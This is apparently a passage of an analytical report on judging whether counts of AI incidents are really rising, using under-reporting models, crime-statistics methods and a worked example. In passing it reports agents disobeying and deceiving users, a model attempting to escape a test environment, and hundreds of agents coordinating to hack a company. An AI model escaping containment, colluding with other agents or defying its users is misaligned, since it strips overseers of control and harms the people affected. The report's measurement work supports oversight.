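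Better evidence could have the same effect. Suppose 650 people post about an agent's real misbehavior in each period. If 10% of them include a convincing screenshot in the first period and 29% do in the last, the count rises from 65 to about 189, a factor of 2.9, with no change in the agents' behavior. Users might learn from other posts that a full log is more convincing than a complaint. Coding agents also tend to leave a record of each command, which makes their mistakes easier to document than a chatbot's.

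OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, appeared in November 2025, late in the first period, and many of the paper's examples involve it. The scoring model records the product and company behind each incident, so CLTR could recalculate the trend without OpenClaw, as an analyst can remove Amazon from the child abuse figures. If the rise mostly disappeared, the cause would be a single product, whether because it was unusually prone to incidents or because so many people had started using it. If incidents involving older products also rose steeply, a broader change would be more likely.

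New products also affect the search. The search terms include OpenClaw and Google's Antigravity, another tool from November 2025, but the paper doesn't say when the researchers added them. Adding them partway through would have made later posts easier to find. Even a single list used for the whole period could find a larger share of the later posts, if the researchers wrote it when those products were already famous. The effect is probably limited, because many posts about a new tool also mention "AI" or an older model.

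A famous case, such as the deleted emails, could distort the trend. The original post's ID number on X dates it to late February 2026, within the last period. Removing duplicates stops the 112 posts from counting as 112 incidents. But other users may have read about the case, checked their own agents' logs and posted what they found, including events from weeks earlier. Removing duplicates would rightly leave these posts in, because they describe real, separate incidents, but the jump in the count would still be due to publicity.

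### A closer comparison series

A better comparison series would be posts that show an agent making an ordinary mistake, such as a coding agent misreading a file or writing a program that crashes. More agent use, better screenshots and popular new products should raise the number of these posts too, but a greater tendency among agents to disobey should not. The observatory may already have much of the data, because its scoring model flags posts that describe mundane errors.

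If well-documented ordinary mistakes also rose by a factor of 4.9, the rise in disobedience would probably reflect more use or better evidence. If ordinary mistakes only doubled, a factor of about 2.5 would be left to explain (4.9 / 2). However, newer models may make fewer ordinary mistakes, which would make disobedience per use appear to grow faster than it really did. Analysts could partly check for this by using several kinds of mistakes, including some that new models make about as often as old ones.

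Surveying developers repeatedly, as suggested for deepfake victims, could show whether the share of incidents that reach X is changing. The survey would also include developers whose employers don't allow them to share transcripts. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect this restriction to keep many cases off X.

### The rest of 2026

The observatory's count rose again in the summer. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news article, gives figures from a report CLTR published on August 28. The table adds the study's two periods and converts all the counts to daily rates.

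| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| Oct. 12–Nov. 12, 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| Feb. 9–March 12, 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to Aug. 7, 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

July's daily incident rate was about the same as in February and March. Headlines such as The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) focused on the near doubling from June to July, but June was a low month. The 30 days to August 7 set a record of 11.3 incidents a day, only about 8% above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March.

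If people used agents more in July than in March, recorded incidents per use must have fallen. With 50% more use and the same number of recorded incidents, the rate would have fallen by a third. Agents may have become better at following instructions, or users may have become less inclined to post about familiar failures.

The jump between June and July is too large to be chance, but a month is a short time for agents' behavior or use to change that much. Publicity could have contributed, because incidents in several AI companies' tests made the news that summer. The coverage doesn't include July figures for the two comparison series, which would help show whether people were simply talking more about rogue AI.

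A change of method could also have affected the count. CLTR has had reasons to update its model and search terms, because models newer than Claude Opus 4.6 and new agent products have come out. It is unclear from the coverage whether CLTR updated either. Because so many incidents score exactly 5, even a small change in the scoring could create a break in the series. CLTR could check for this by running the posts from March through its current system.

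The observatory warns that its figures depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to discuss problems in public, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian report *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026). Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that software developers posted most of this year's cases, so the count may be a poor measure of incidents among people who use AI for other things. The same article reports that a growing share of incidents involved more serious deception or disobedience, although most caused no significant harm.

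The July figure added to the total in another database, the OECD's monitor, which logged news of the increase as an AI incident titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Composite entries like this one also inflated the monitor's count of chatbot self-harm cases. If enough journalists write about rising incident counts, the count in a database that treats those articles as incidents will rise too.

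### Incidents inside AI companies

AI companies can see far more of their models' behavior than users post on X. The figure that Mills reported for September 2026, tens of thousands of incidents under investigation by OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers, comes from unnamed sources and covers several different things:

- behavior in the companies' own tests as well as in real use, including some tests in which staff deliberately tried to make a model misbehave
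- failed attempts to get around safeguards as well as successful ones
- actions that outside evaluators would consider problematic, most of which had no known harmful effect in the real world

The observatory tries to exclude experiments, so its 306 incidents in July aren't a sample of these tens of thousands.

The companies' total also depends on how much they test. Mills reports that Anthropic and other developers carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. In one set of experiments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape a closed test environment in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, doubling the number of runs from 200,000 to 400,000 would raise the number of attempts from 3,000 to 6,000 with no change in the model. The 1.5% isn't a general rate of misbehavior, because Anthropic designed those tasks to be impossible without escaping.

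The number of incidents also depends on what is treated as one incident. Hundreds of OpenAI agents coordinated through a message board and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the most severe case his company had seen. A log with one entry per agent would have hundreds of entries for this case, while a news database would probably have one.

The total came from internal assessments and from investigations into the models' behavior, many of which were still under way. Altman said OpenAI's review was going more slowly than the company wanted. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards, and Anthropic commissioned an outside safety organization to examine its models.

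Such reviews find incidents that nobody had noticed. Matias and Zhang write that after OpenAI's case became public, developers quickly found similar cases at other firms. As with the IWF's analysts, searching harder is enough to raise the count, so the figure of tens of thousands doesn't show a trend.

The companies could produce a trend from their own logs. *Anthropic Answers an Extinction Warning By Checking 481 Million Transcripts* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and said it found no evidence of coordination between agents. A company could search a random sample of real-world transcripts each month, using the same instructions each time, and publish the number of incidents and the number of transcripts searched. If one transcript in 10,000 showed an agent defying its user, a sample of a million would contain about 100 cases. A rise to 150 in a sample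 of the same size the next month would be hard to explain by chance, and more use of agents wouldn't cause it unless the kinds of tasks people gave them had also changed.

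## What the cases share: a procedure for judging a rise

An incident count can grow because E, h, p or f changed. In each of the nine cases, researchers needed evidence beyond the total to work out which had changed, such as a survey of victims, a mileage estimate or a breakdown by company. The cases suggest an order in which to look for such evidence and show why an analyst can often give only a range.

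### The nine cases side by side

| What people counted | What moved | What revealed it | What stayed unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI incidents in the news, up 55% in 2025 | p and f, perhaps also E and h | Older editions of the same count; a reading of individual entries | How much of the rise is real |
| US driverless-car crashes, up 90% in 2025 | E rose about 3.3-fold; h probably fell; a new rule lowered p and f | Mileage estimates and the text of the rule | How far h fell |
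| Bad chatbot replies about self-harm, up an estimated 1.7-fold in 2025 | E tripled; h probably fell by the end of the year | OpenAI's own figures | How far h fell between the two years |
| Deepfake incidents in the news, up steeply since 2023 | Probably E; perhaps h and p | Surveys, which showed how much the news misses | Whether the number of victims is growing |
| Child abuse reports linked to AI, up 22-fold in 2025 | Mostly f | A breakdown by company | How much of the remaining growth is misuse and how much is detection |
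| AI agents disobeying users, in posts on X, up 4.9-fold | p, through more talk about AI; the rest could be E, h or better evidence | A count of related posts | How much more people used agents |
| Serious violence in US police records, up 116% from 1973 to 1995 | p | A survey of victims, supported by homicide figures | Why the two sources disagreed so much over 2022 |
| Recorded crime in England and Wales, up 7% in 2002/03 | p | Police incident logs and a survey | Whether crime fell or stayed flat |
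| Killings by US police on a federal list, up 65% by 2011 | p | The overlap with an FBI list | How strongly the two lists depend on each other |

In all three crime cases, better recording explains most or all of the rise. Researchers studied these figures closely because something about them looked wrong. The cases therefore aren't a fair sample of rising counts, and they don't show that most rises in AI incidents have the same explanation.

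Only two of the AI cases, driverless cars and chatbots, have a usable estimate of harm per use, and in both it probably fell. A few companies run these products and record how much people use them. Deepfake fraud has no such operator to record its use, so the two declines are weak evidence about deliberate misuse.

### What carries over from crime statistics

The methods for checking how editors keep a record also work for AI incident databases, with almost no change. Using only the database's own files, its editors can apply two definitions side by side, audit a sample of rejected submissions, save dated copies and publish a breakdown by contributor.

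Exposure is harder to measure. Crime rates use a population that a census counts, although even population figures can disagree. Brame and colleagues found that the state's 2009 estimate for Fayetteville, North Carolina, was 205,285 people, 18% more than the federal estimate of 173,995. But a city's population rarely changes much in a year, so a criminologist who compares one year with the next can often treat E as fixed. Use of an AI product can double or triple in a year, and often only the company knows by how much.

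Also, unlike burglary victims, people targeted by a secret deepfake or an unfair hiring model may not know they were harmed. A survey can therefore give only a minimum count of some AI harms, and it misses others entirely.

AI failures are also more likely than burglaries to share a cause. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, three companies supply the models behind over 80% of deployments, so one defect could harm thousands of customers on the same day. The usual margins of error are calculated as if events were independent, so they are too narrow when many events share a cause. Analysts can partly address this by counting separate causes as well as harms.

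The hardest difference to work around is how fast AI changes. According to the same blueprint, the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own is doubling roughly every four months, or eightfold in a year. Analysts needed two decades of survey data to show how far American police recording had drifted. An estimate of p for a chatbot could be out of date before anyone publishes it, because the product, its users and the press's interest in it may all have changed. Analysts of AI incidents need faster sources, such as monthly samples of company logs. They also need definitions that describe the harm rather than the technology, so that a series can outlast any one product.

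### The procedure

The steps below go roughly from least to most effort. The first five mostly require the record and some knowledge of how people compiled it.

1. *Define the event.* Write down who could be harmed, what exposes them, what counts as harm and which periods to compare. Do this before looking at the totals, because an analyst who chooses afterwards can usually find a definition under which the count rises.
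2. *List every change of rule and source.* Include changes outside the database, such as a new law, a helpline or a "report" button in an app. Don't calculate growth across such a change unless someone counted the same period both ways.
3. *Compare equal vintages.* Read each year's count the same length of time after the year ended. If nobody saved the older counts, leave out the newest year. Waiting can lower a count as well as raise it, since companies and police forces sometimes withdraw reports months later.
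4. *Remove false entries.* Apply the same test to both periods, ideally without knowing which period an entry comes from. If there are too many entries to read, check a random sample from each. If the false share rises from 10% to 25%, as in the earlier example, growth of 1.56-fold is really 1.3-fold.
5. *Split by severity and by reporter.* See whether the rise appears among serious events as well as minor ones, and among most reporters or only one. Leave out a dominant reporter only if there is separate evidence that its method changed or its entries are wrong.
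6. *Find a series with different biases.* Two databases that read the same newspapers will rise together whenever journalists take more interest. Coroners' files, insurance claims and surveys miss events for other reasons, so their agreement is worth more.
7. *Find exposure.* The measure has to cover the same places, products and people as the count. Where it is an estimate, keep its highest and lowest plausible values.
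8. *Estimate coverage.* A trend requires p for both periods, or at least the ratio between them. A single estimate of p is enough to correct a level but not to correct growth.
9. *State a range or abstain.* Carry the high and low values through to the answer. If the range for the quantity in question includes both a rise and a fall, say that the direction is unknown.

The order matters most for steps 4 and 8, because leftover duplicates distort any estimate of coverage that relies on overlapping lists.

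An analyst can sometimes stop early. At step 4, the apparent tenfold rise in chatbot self-harm cases in the OECD's monitor shrank to a change from one case to three, too few to establish a trend even with a measure of exposure. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a failed attempt is still useful because it shows which data are missing. That is true if the analyst says which step failed, since a missing usage figure and a missing survey need different remedies.

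### Why counts alone can't separate the causes

Even without false entries, a count gives only the product of E, h and p. More years of data make the measurement of that product more precise but don't separate the three factors, because each year adds one known number and up to three unknown ones.

Statisticians have the same problem with disease reports. Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018), in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, use a model with two layers. The true number of cases, y, varies randomly around an average λ. Each case then has a probability π of reaching the record, which gives the recorded number, z:

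y ~ Poisson(λ)

z ~ Binomial(y, π)

Together these imply that z ~ Poisson(πλ). In the notation for AI incidents, λ is E × h and π is p. The distribution of the recorded count depends only on the product πλ, so a high rate of disease with poor reporting can fit the data just as well as a low rate with good reporting.

At least four kinds of extra information can break the tie.

A *validation sample* is a set of events that the analyst knows about from a source other than the database. Suppose court files contain 200 AI harms from one year and the database includes 30 of them, so p is about 15%. For the next year, it includes 45 of 200, or 22.5%. Recording seems to have improved 1.5-fold, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 1.0 to 2.3. The analyst would need over 1,000 known events a year to narrow the interval to within 20% either way. The sample can also mislead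 if cases that reach court are unusually newsworthy.

A *survey* estimates the true total directly and can record whether victims reported what happened. A *bound* replaces a missing number with its highest and lowest credible values. The result is a range instead of a single answer, but it may still show whether the total rose or fell.

*Repeat reports* of the same event can help too. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, studied calls to city governments about problems such as fallen trees. The first call establishes that a tree is down. The number of further calls before the city deals with it shows how readily people nearby report such things:

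reporting rate = repeat calls / days between the first call and the response

If 50 fallen trees attract 100 repeat calls over a combined 500 days, residents make 0.2 calls per tree per day. At that rate, the first call about a newly fallen tree would come after an average of five days. Liu and colleagues prove that without the repeat calls, nobody could separate the reporting rate from the number of fallen trees. They applied the method to over 100,000 reports in New York and over 900,000 in Chicago, and found that some neighborhoods report problems three times as quickly as others.

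The method would probably fail on the AI Incident Database, even though the database keeps repeat reports, about four per incident. The method assumes that people report independently, but newspapers copy each other's stories. Ten articles about one chatbot failure show that the story was popular, but not that the press would have covered a similar failure elsewhere. The method is better suited to complaints that users send privately to a company, as long as the company keeps the duplicates.

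### Models that correct for under-reporting

Stoner and colleagues applied their model to tuberculosis in 557 regions of Brazil from 2012 to 2014. They let the true rate depend on unemployment, urbanization, crowded housing and the share of indigenous people. They let the reporting rate depend on how often treatment began within a day of diagnosis, as a sign of how well a region's surveillance worked.

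Differences between regions can show how these factors matter, but not the overall reporting rate. For that, Stoner and colleagues relied on World Health Organization estimates, which were 91%, 84% and 87% for the three years. To allow for error, they assumed that the rate in a typical region was probably between about 70% and 96%. Using their model, they estimated that tens of thousands of cases a year may have gone unreported. Regions with the slowest treatment reported cases at about two-thirds the rate of those with the fastest.

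The answer depends on the starting assumption. In simulations, the data partly corrected an assumption that was moderately wrong, but one that was far off and held too confidently led to bad estimates. Uncertainty fell more when some counts were known to be complete than when the analyst started with a narrower assumption.

The model also can't distinguish factors that affect the disease from factors that affect its reporting. The analyst has to decide which is which, and a wrong choice distorts the corrected counts. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) tests a model of this type on injuries from violence. It treats hospital admissions as the "recorded" cases and uses them to estimate the total, including patients treated without admission. Every factor that affected the chance of admission also affected the rate of injury, so the model couldn't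 separate the two without added constraints. The analysts chose suitable constraints by looking at the true rates, which would be unknown in a real case of under-reporting.

AI incidents would probably pose the same problem. Countries where people use AI heavily are also likely to have more technology reporters, so the same factor raises both harm and recording. AI incidents also have no equivalent of the WHO's 84% to 91%. If an editor can say only that the database catches between 1% and 20% of events, the 362 incidents counted for 2025 imply anything from about 1,800 to 36,000. A model would make that estimate look more precise without improving it much.

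Two related models address other parts of the problem. *Multivariate Hierarchical Frameworks for Modelling Delayed Reporting in Count Data* (2019) models both late reports and reports that never arrive, which would suit a database that keeps adding old incidents. Koslovsky, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Bayesian Framework for Modeling Measurement Error in Multinomial Data*, model missed and misclassified events (p and f) together and apply their model to official crime data. Both models also need information from outside the counts. For misclassified events, the most practical source is a hand-checked subset of entries.

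### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

Analysts who lack a good estimate of p can still determine what the data rule out. Manski and Molinari did this in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (2020), early in the pandemic, when only 1.2% of Italians had taken a test. If nothing was known about the untested, the share of the population ever infected could have been almost anything.

They narrowed it by assuming that positive results were always right but that between 10% and 40% of negative results were wrong. They also assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested ones, because doctors mostly tested people with symptoms. Under these assumptions, between 0.3% and 51% of Italians had been infected by April 6, 2020. That range is very wide, but it still implied that at most 8.6% of infected Italians had died, well below the 12.5% among confirmed cases.

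A similar assumption could help with AI incidents. If journalists are at least as likely to cover a fatal incident as any other kind, the share of fatal incidents in a news database is an upper limit on their share of all incidents. For example, if 10% of the database's entries involve a death, then at most 10% of all incidents do.

Brame and colleagues estimated a range for the true number of burglaries in each city and year by dividing the police count by the highest and lowest plausible shares of burglaries that victims report. In Asheville, North Carolina, recorded burglaries rose from 457 in 2010 to 555 in 2011. The estimated true number was 735 to 838 in 2010 and 1,004 to 1,156 in 2011. These ranges don't overlap, so burglary rose. In Charlotte, the police count fell by 13%, but the ranges overlap, so we don't know whether burglary rose or fell.

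Their ranges are probably too narrow, because they come from a national survey's margin of error, which reflects chance in the national sample, not how much cities differ. But the finding for Asheville seems to hold. If the city's reporting rate started at the national rate of 59%, it would have had to reach about 71% to explain the whole increase, in a year when the national rate fell to 52%.

Sensitivity analysis, a related method, repeats a calculation under different assumptions. With police data, an analyst assumes a recording rate, scales the counts up to match, reruns the analysis, and tries other rates. The rate may also depend on the policy the analyst wants to evaluate. *Measurement Error in Criminal Justice Data* warns that errors in crime data are frequently related to the policies under study, and that even small errors can have considerable consequences.

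For example, suppose a chatbot company adds a safeguard and a "report" button in the same month, and complaints rise from 200 to 260. If the button made users 1.3 times as likely to complain, harm didn't change. If it made them 1.6 times as likely, harm fell by 19% (1.3 / 1.6 = 0.81). Without an estimate of the button's effect, the company can't tell whether the safeguard worked.

Manski and Molinari object that analysts often try a few strong, unrealistic assumptions and report a single figure for each, so the range of those figures can exclude the true value. An analyst can avoid this by first choosing limits wide enough to defend and then varying one assumption at a time within them. The limits give the range to report, and the variations show which missing number matters most.

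### A worked example

Suppose a count grows 1.56-fold in a year, after the analyst has compared equal vintages and removed false entries. Usage figures are patchy, but exposure grew somewhere between 1.5-fold and 3-fold. The recording probability changed by a factor between 0.8, if journalists lost interest in routine failures, and 1.5, if editors searched harder. The change in harm per use is

h₂/h₁ = 1.56 / (E₂/E₁ × p₂/p₁)

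The lowest value is 1.56 / (3 × 1.5) = 0.35, and the highest is 1.56 / (1.5 × 0.8) = 1.30. Harm per use may have changed by anything from a 65% fall to a 30% rise, so we can't tell whether it rose or fell.

Total harm is easier to estimate because its formula doesn't include exposure. It changed by a factor of 1.56 divided by the change in p. That factor is between 1.04 and 1.95, so total harm rose, though perhaps by very little.

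The table shows how much one more measurement would help, using a value near the middle of each range.

| What the analyst learns | Change in harm per use | Change in total harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0.35 to 1.30 | 1.04 to 1.95 |
| Exposure doubled | 0.52 to 0.98 | 1.04 to 1.95 |
| p grew by a factor of 1.1 | 0.47 to 0.95 | 1.42 |
| Both | 0.71 | 1.42 |

When estimating harm per use, measuring exposure removes slightly more uncertainty than measuring p, because the highest plausible value of exposure is 2 times its lowest, compared with 1.9 times for p. Exposure is also often easier to measure, since a company can get it from its logs. For total harm, only a better estimate of p would help.

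A single measurement of exposure may not show whether harm per use rose or fell. If exposure grew only 1.6-fold, harm per use could be anywhere from 0.65 to 1.22 times its earlier level. A fall is certain only if exposure grew at least 1.95-fold.

The range also assumes that any value of E can occur with any value of p. If failures stop being news as a product spreads, high values of E occur with low values of p. An E of 3 with a p of 0.8 gives 0.65, and an E of 1.5 with a p of 1.5 gives 0.69, so harm per use would have fallen by about a third. But if a popular product attracts more reporters, E and p rise together and the full range still applies. An analyst would need evidence about how coverage changes with use before choosing the narrower range.

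Even the finding about total harm could be wrong if an analyst skips the check for false entries. If real entries grew only 1.3-fold, as in the example under step 4, total harm changed by a factor between 0.87 and 1.63, so whether it rose or fell is also unknown.

The assumed 1.5-fold rise in p is not extreme. When the US program that counted deaths during arrest began searching the web, its estimated coverage of killings by police rose from 46% to 69%, also a factor of 1.5.

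### The severity test

Splitting a count by severity can give a clue about p without outside data. Serious events tend to get recorded anyway, so better recording should mostly add minor ones. A rise that includes serious events is therefore more likely to be real than one confined to minor events, which suggests a change in p.

The reasoning rests on a simple limit. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so

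growth in real events ≥ growth in recorded events × p in the first year

Suppose recorded deaths grow 1.56-fold and the record held 80% of deaths at the start. Real deaths then grew at least 1.25-fold (1.56 × 0.8), even if the record is now complete. If the record held only 5% of minor events at the start, the same growth in recorded minor events doesn't show that real ones increased, because the minimum is only 0.08 times the starting number (1.56 × 0.05).

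Some evidence suggests that serious problems are more likely to be recorded. Liu and colleagues found that residents report hazardous street problems at substantially higher rates than others. The 2002 recording rule in England and Wales raised recorded violence, which includes many minor scuffles, far more than recorded robbery.

The test fails if serious events are also poorly recorded. In England and Wales, for example, better recording after 2014 raised the count of sexual offences too. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction* (Wu and Frias-Martinez, 2024), people who didn't report a crime once mostly explained that it was too trivial, but the most common reason is now that the police could do nothing. If people don't report serious crimes because they expect no help, they will report more of them, as well as more minor ones, when the police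 become more responsive.

A death can be recorded without any record of AI's part in it. Coroners register nearly every suicide, but relatives may not check the victim's chatbot history until other cases have been in the news. Recorded AI-related deaths could then rise steeply because more families checked. An analyst who tracked only severe incidents would mistake this for a real increase.

A rise confined to minor events can also be real. A cheap new image app might cause many minor harms and few serious ones, and a safeguard might turn would-be serious failures into minor ones. The opposite pattern, a rise confined to serious events, can be false if journalists have stopped covering trivial failures.

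There may also be too few serious events to test. The test depends on reliable severity labels, but two experts who rated the same AI incidents agreed only modestly on how bad the harm was. It is most reliable for outcomes that take little judgment to identify, such as a death or an air bag deployment, in a field where investigators routinely ask whether AI was involved.

Comparing the worst case from each year is a poor substitute for this test. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that the upper limit of severity appears to be rising, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. That may be right, since agents can now do more damage. But when a database collects more cases in a year, the worst of them will usually be more severe, even if the average case is not. Comparing the share of cases that are serious avoids this problem, but not the other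 problems.

### Decisions that don't need a trend

One objection to this procedure is that it takes too long. Surveys need years, companies withhold usage figures, and people are getting hurt in the meantime. Mengesha and colleagues concede that it would currently be hard to match the available data to the period of a policy, let alone anticipate what governments should do. By the time officials can establish a sound trend, the product may no longer exist.

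Many decisions don't depend on a trend, though. A developer can fix a chatbot after one confirmed case of it encouraging a user to self-harm. A court can award damages, and a school can act against a student who made sexual deepfakes of classmates. A legislature can ban such images because they are harmful, whether or not they are becoming more common. These decisions require proof that the harm occurs and some understanding of how it happens.

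Other decisions depend on how much harm there is now. A helpline has to estimate how many calls it will get, and a government choosing which of two harms to address needs a rough idea of how many people each affects. A count that establishes a minimum may be enough to start with, and a survey can improve on it later.

A regulator checking whether a safeguard reduced harm needs to know how harm per use has changed, and so does a company that cites falling risk as a reason to relax its controls. If the range of estimates includes both a rise and a fall, neither has that evidence. Mengesha and colleagues found plenty of demand for such judgments among the 44 AI risk and safety professionals who answered their questionnaire. Of these, 90% rated the aims of their method as "needed" or "greatly needed", though people who answer such a questionnaire are probably keener than most.

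When a trend matters but its size is uncertain, the decision-maker can check whether the two ends of the range would lead to different choices. In the worked example, total harm rose by between 4% and 95%. An already overstretched police unit can justify hiring at either end, though not the same number of people. The developer's claim that its product became safer is true at only one end, so the developer needs better usage figures before making it.

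Insurers can't wait for a stable trend either, because they have to set a price now. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that they test an AI system directly and use the scores in pricing, much as a cyber insurer might hire someone to try to break into a client's network. Test scores avoid the problem of unreported incidents but may not match what happens in ordinary use. An insurer that also records its clients' usage and claims from the first policy onward could check the scores against actual losses, and would have both E and C for the harms it covers.
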